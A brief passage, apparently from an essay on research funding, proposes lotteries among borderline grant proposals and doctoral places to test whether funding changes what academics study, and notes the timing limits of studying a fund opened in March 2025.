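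A lottery would show more clearly whether funding changes what academics study. The funder could reject the weak proposals, fund the outstanding ones, and draw lots among those its reviewers could not choose between. Institutes could do the same with doctoral places, which would test whether people are easier to influence at the start of their careers. The Challenge Fund opened to applications in March 2025, so even a study of its first applicants could not cover six years of their work before 2031.
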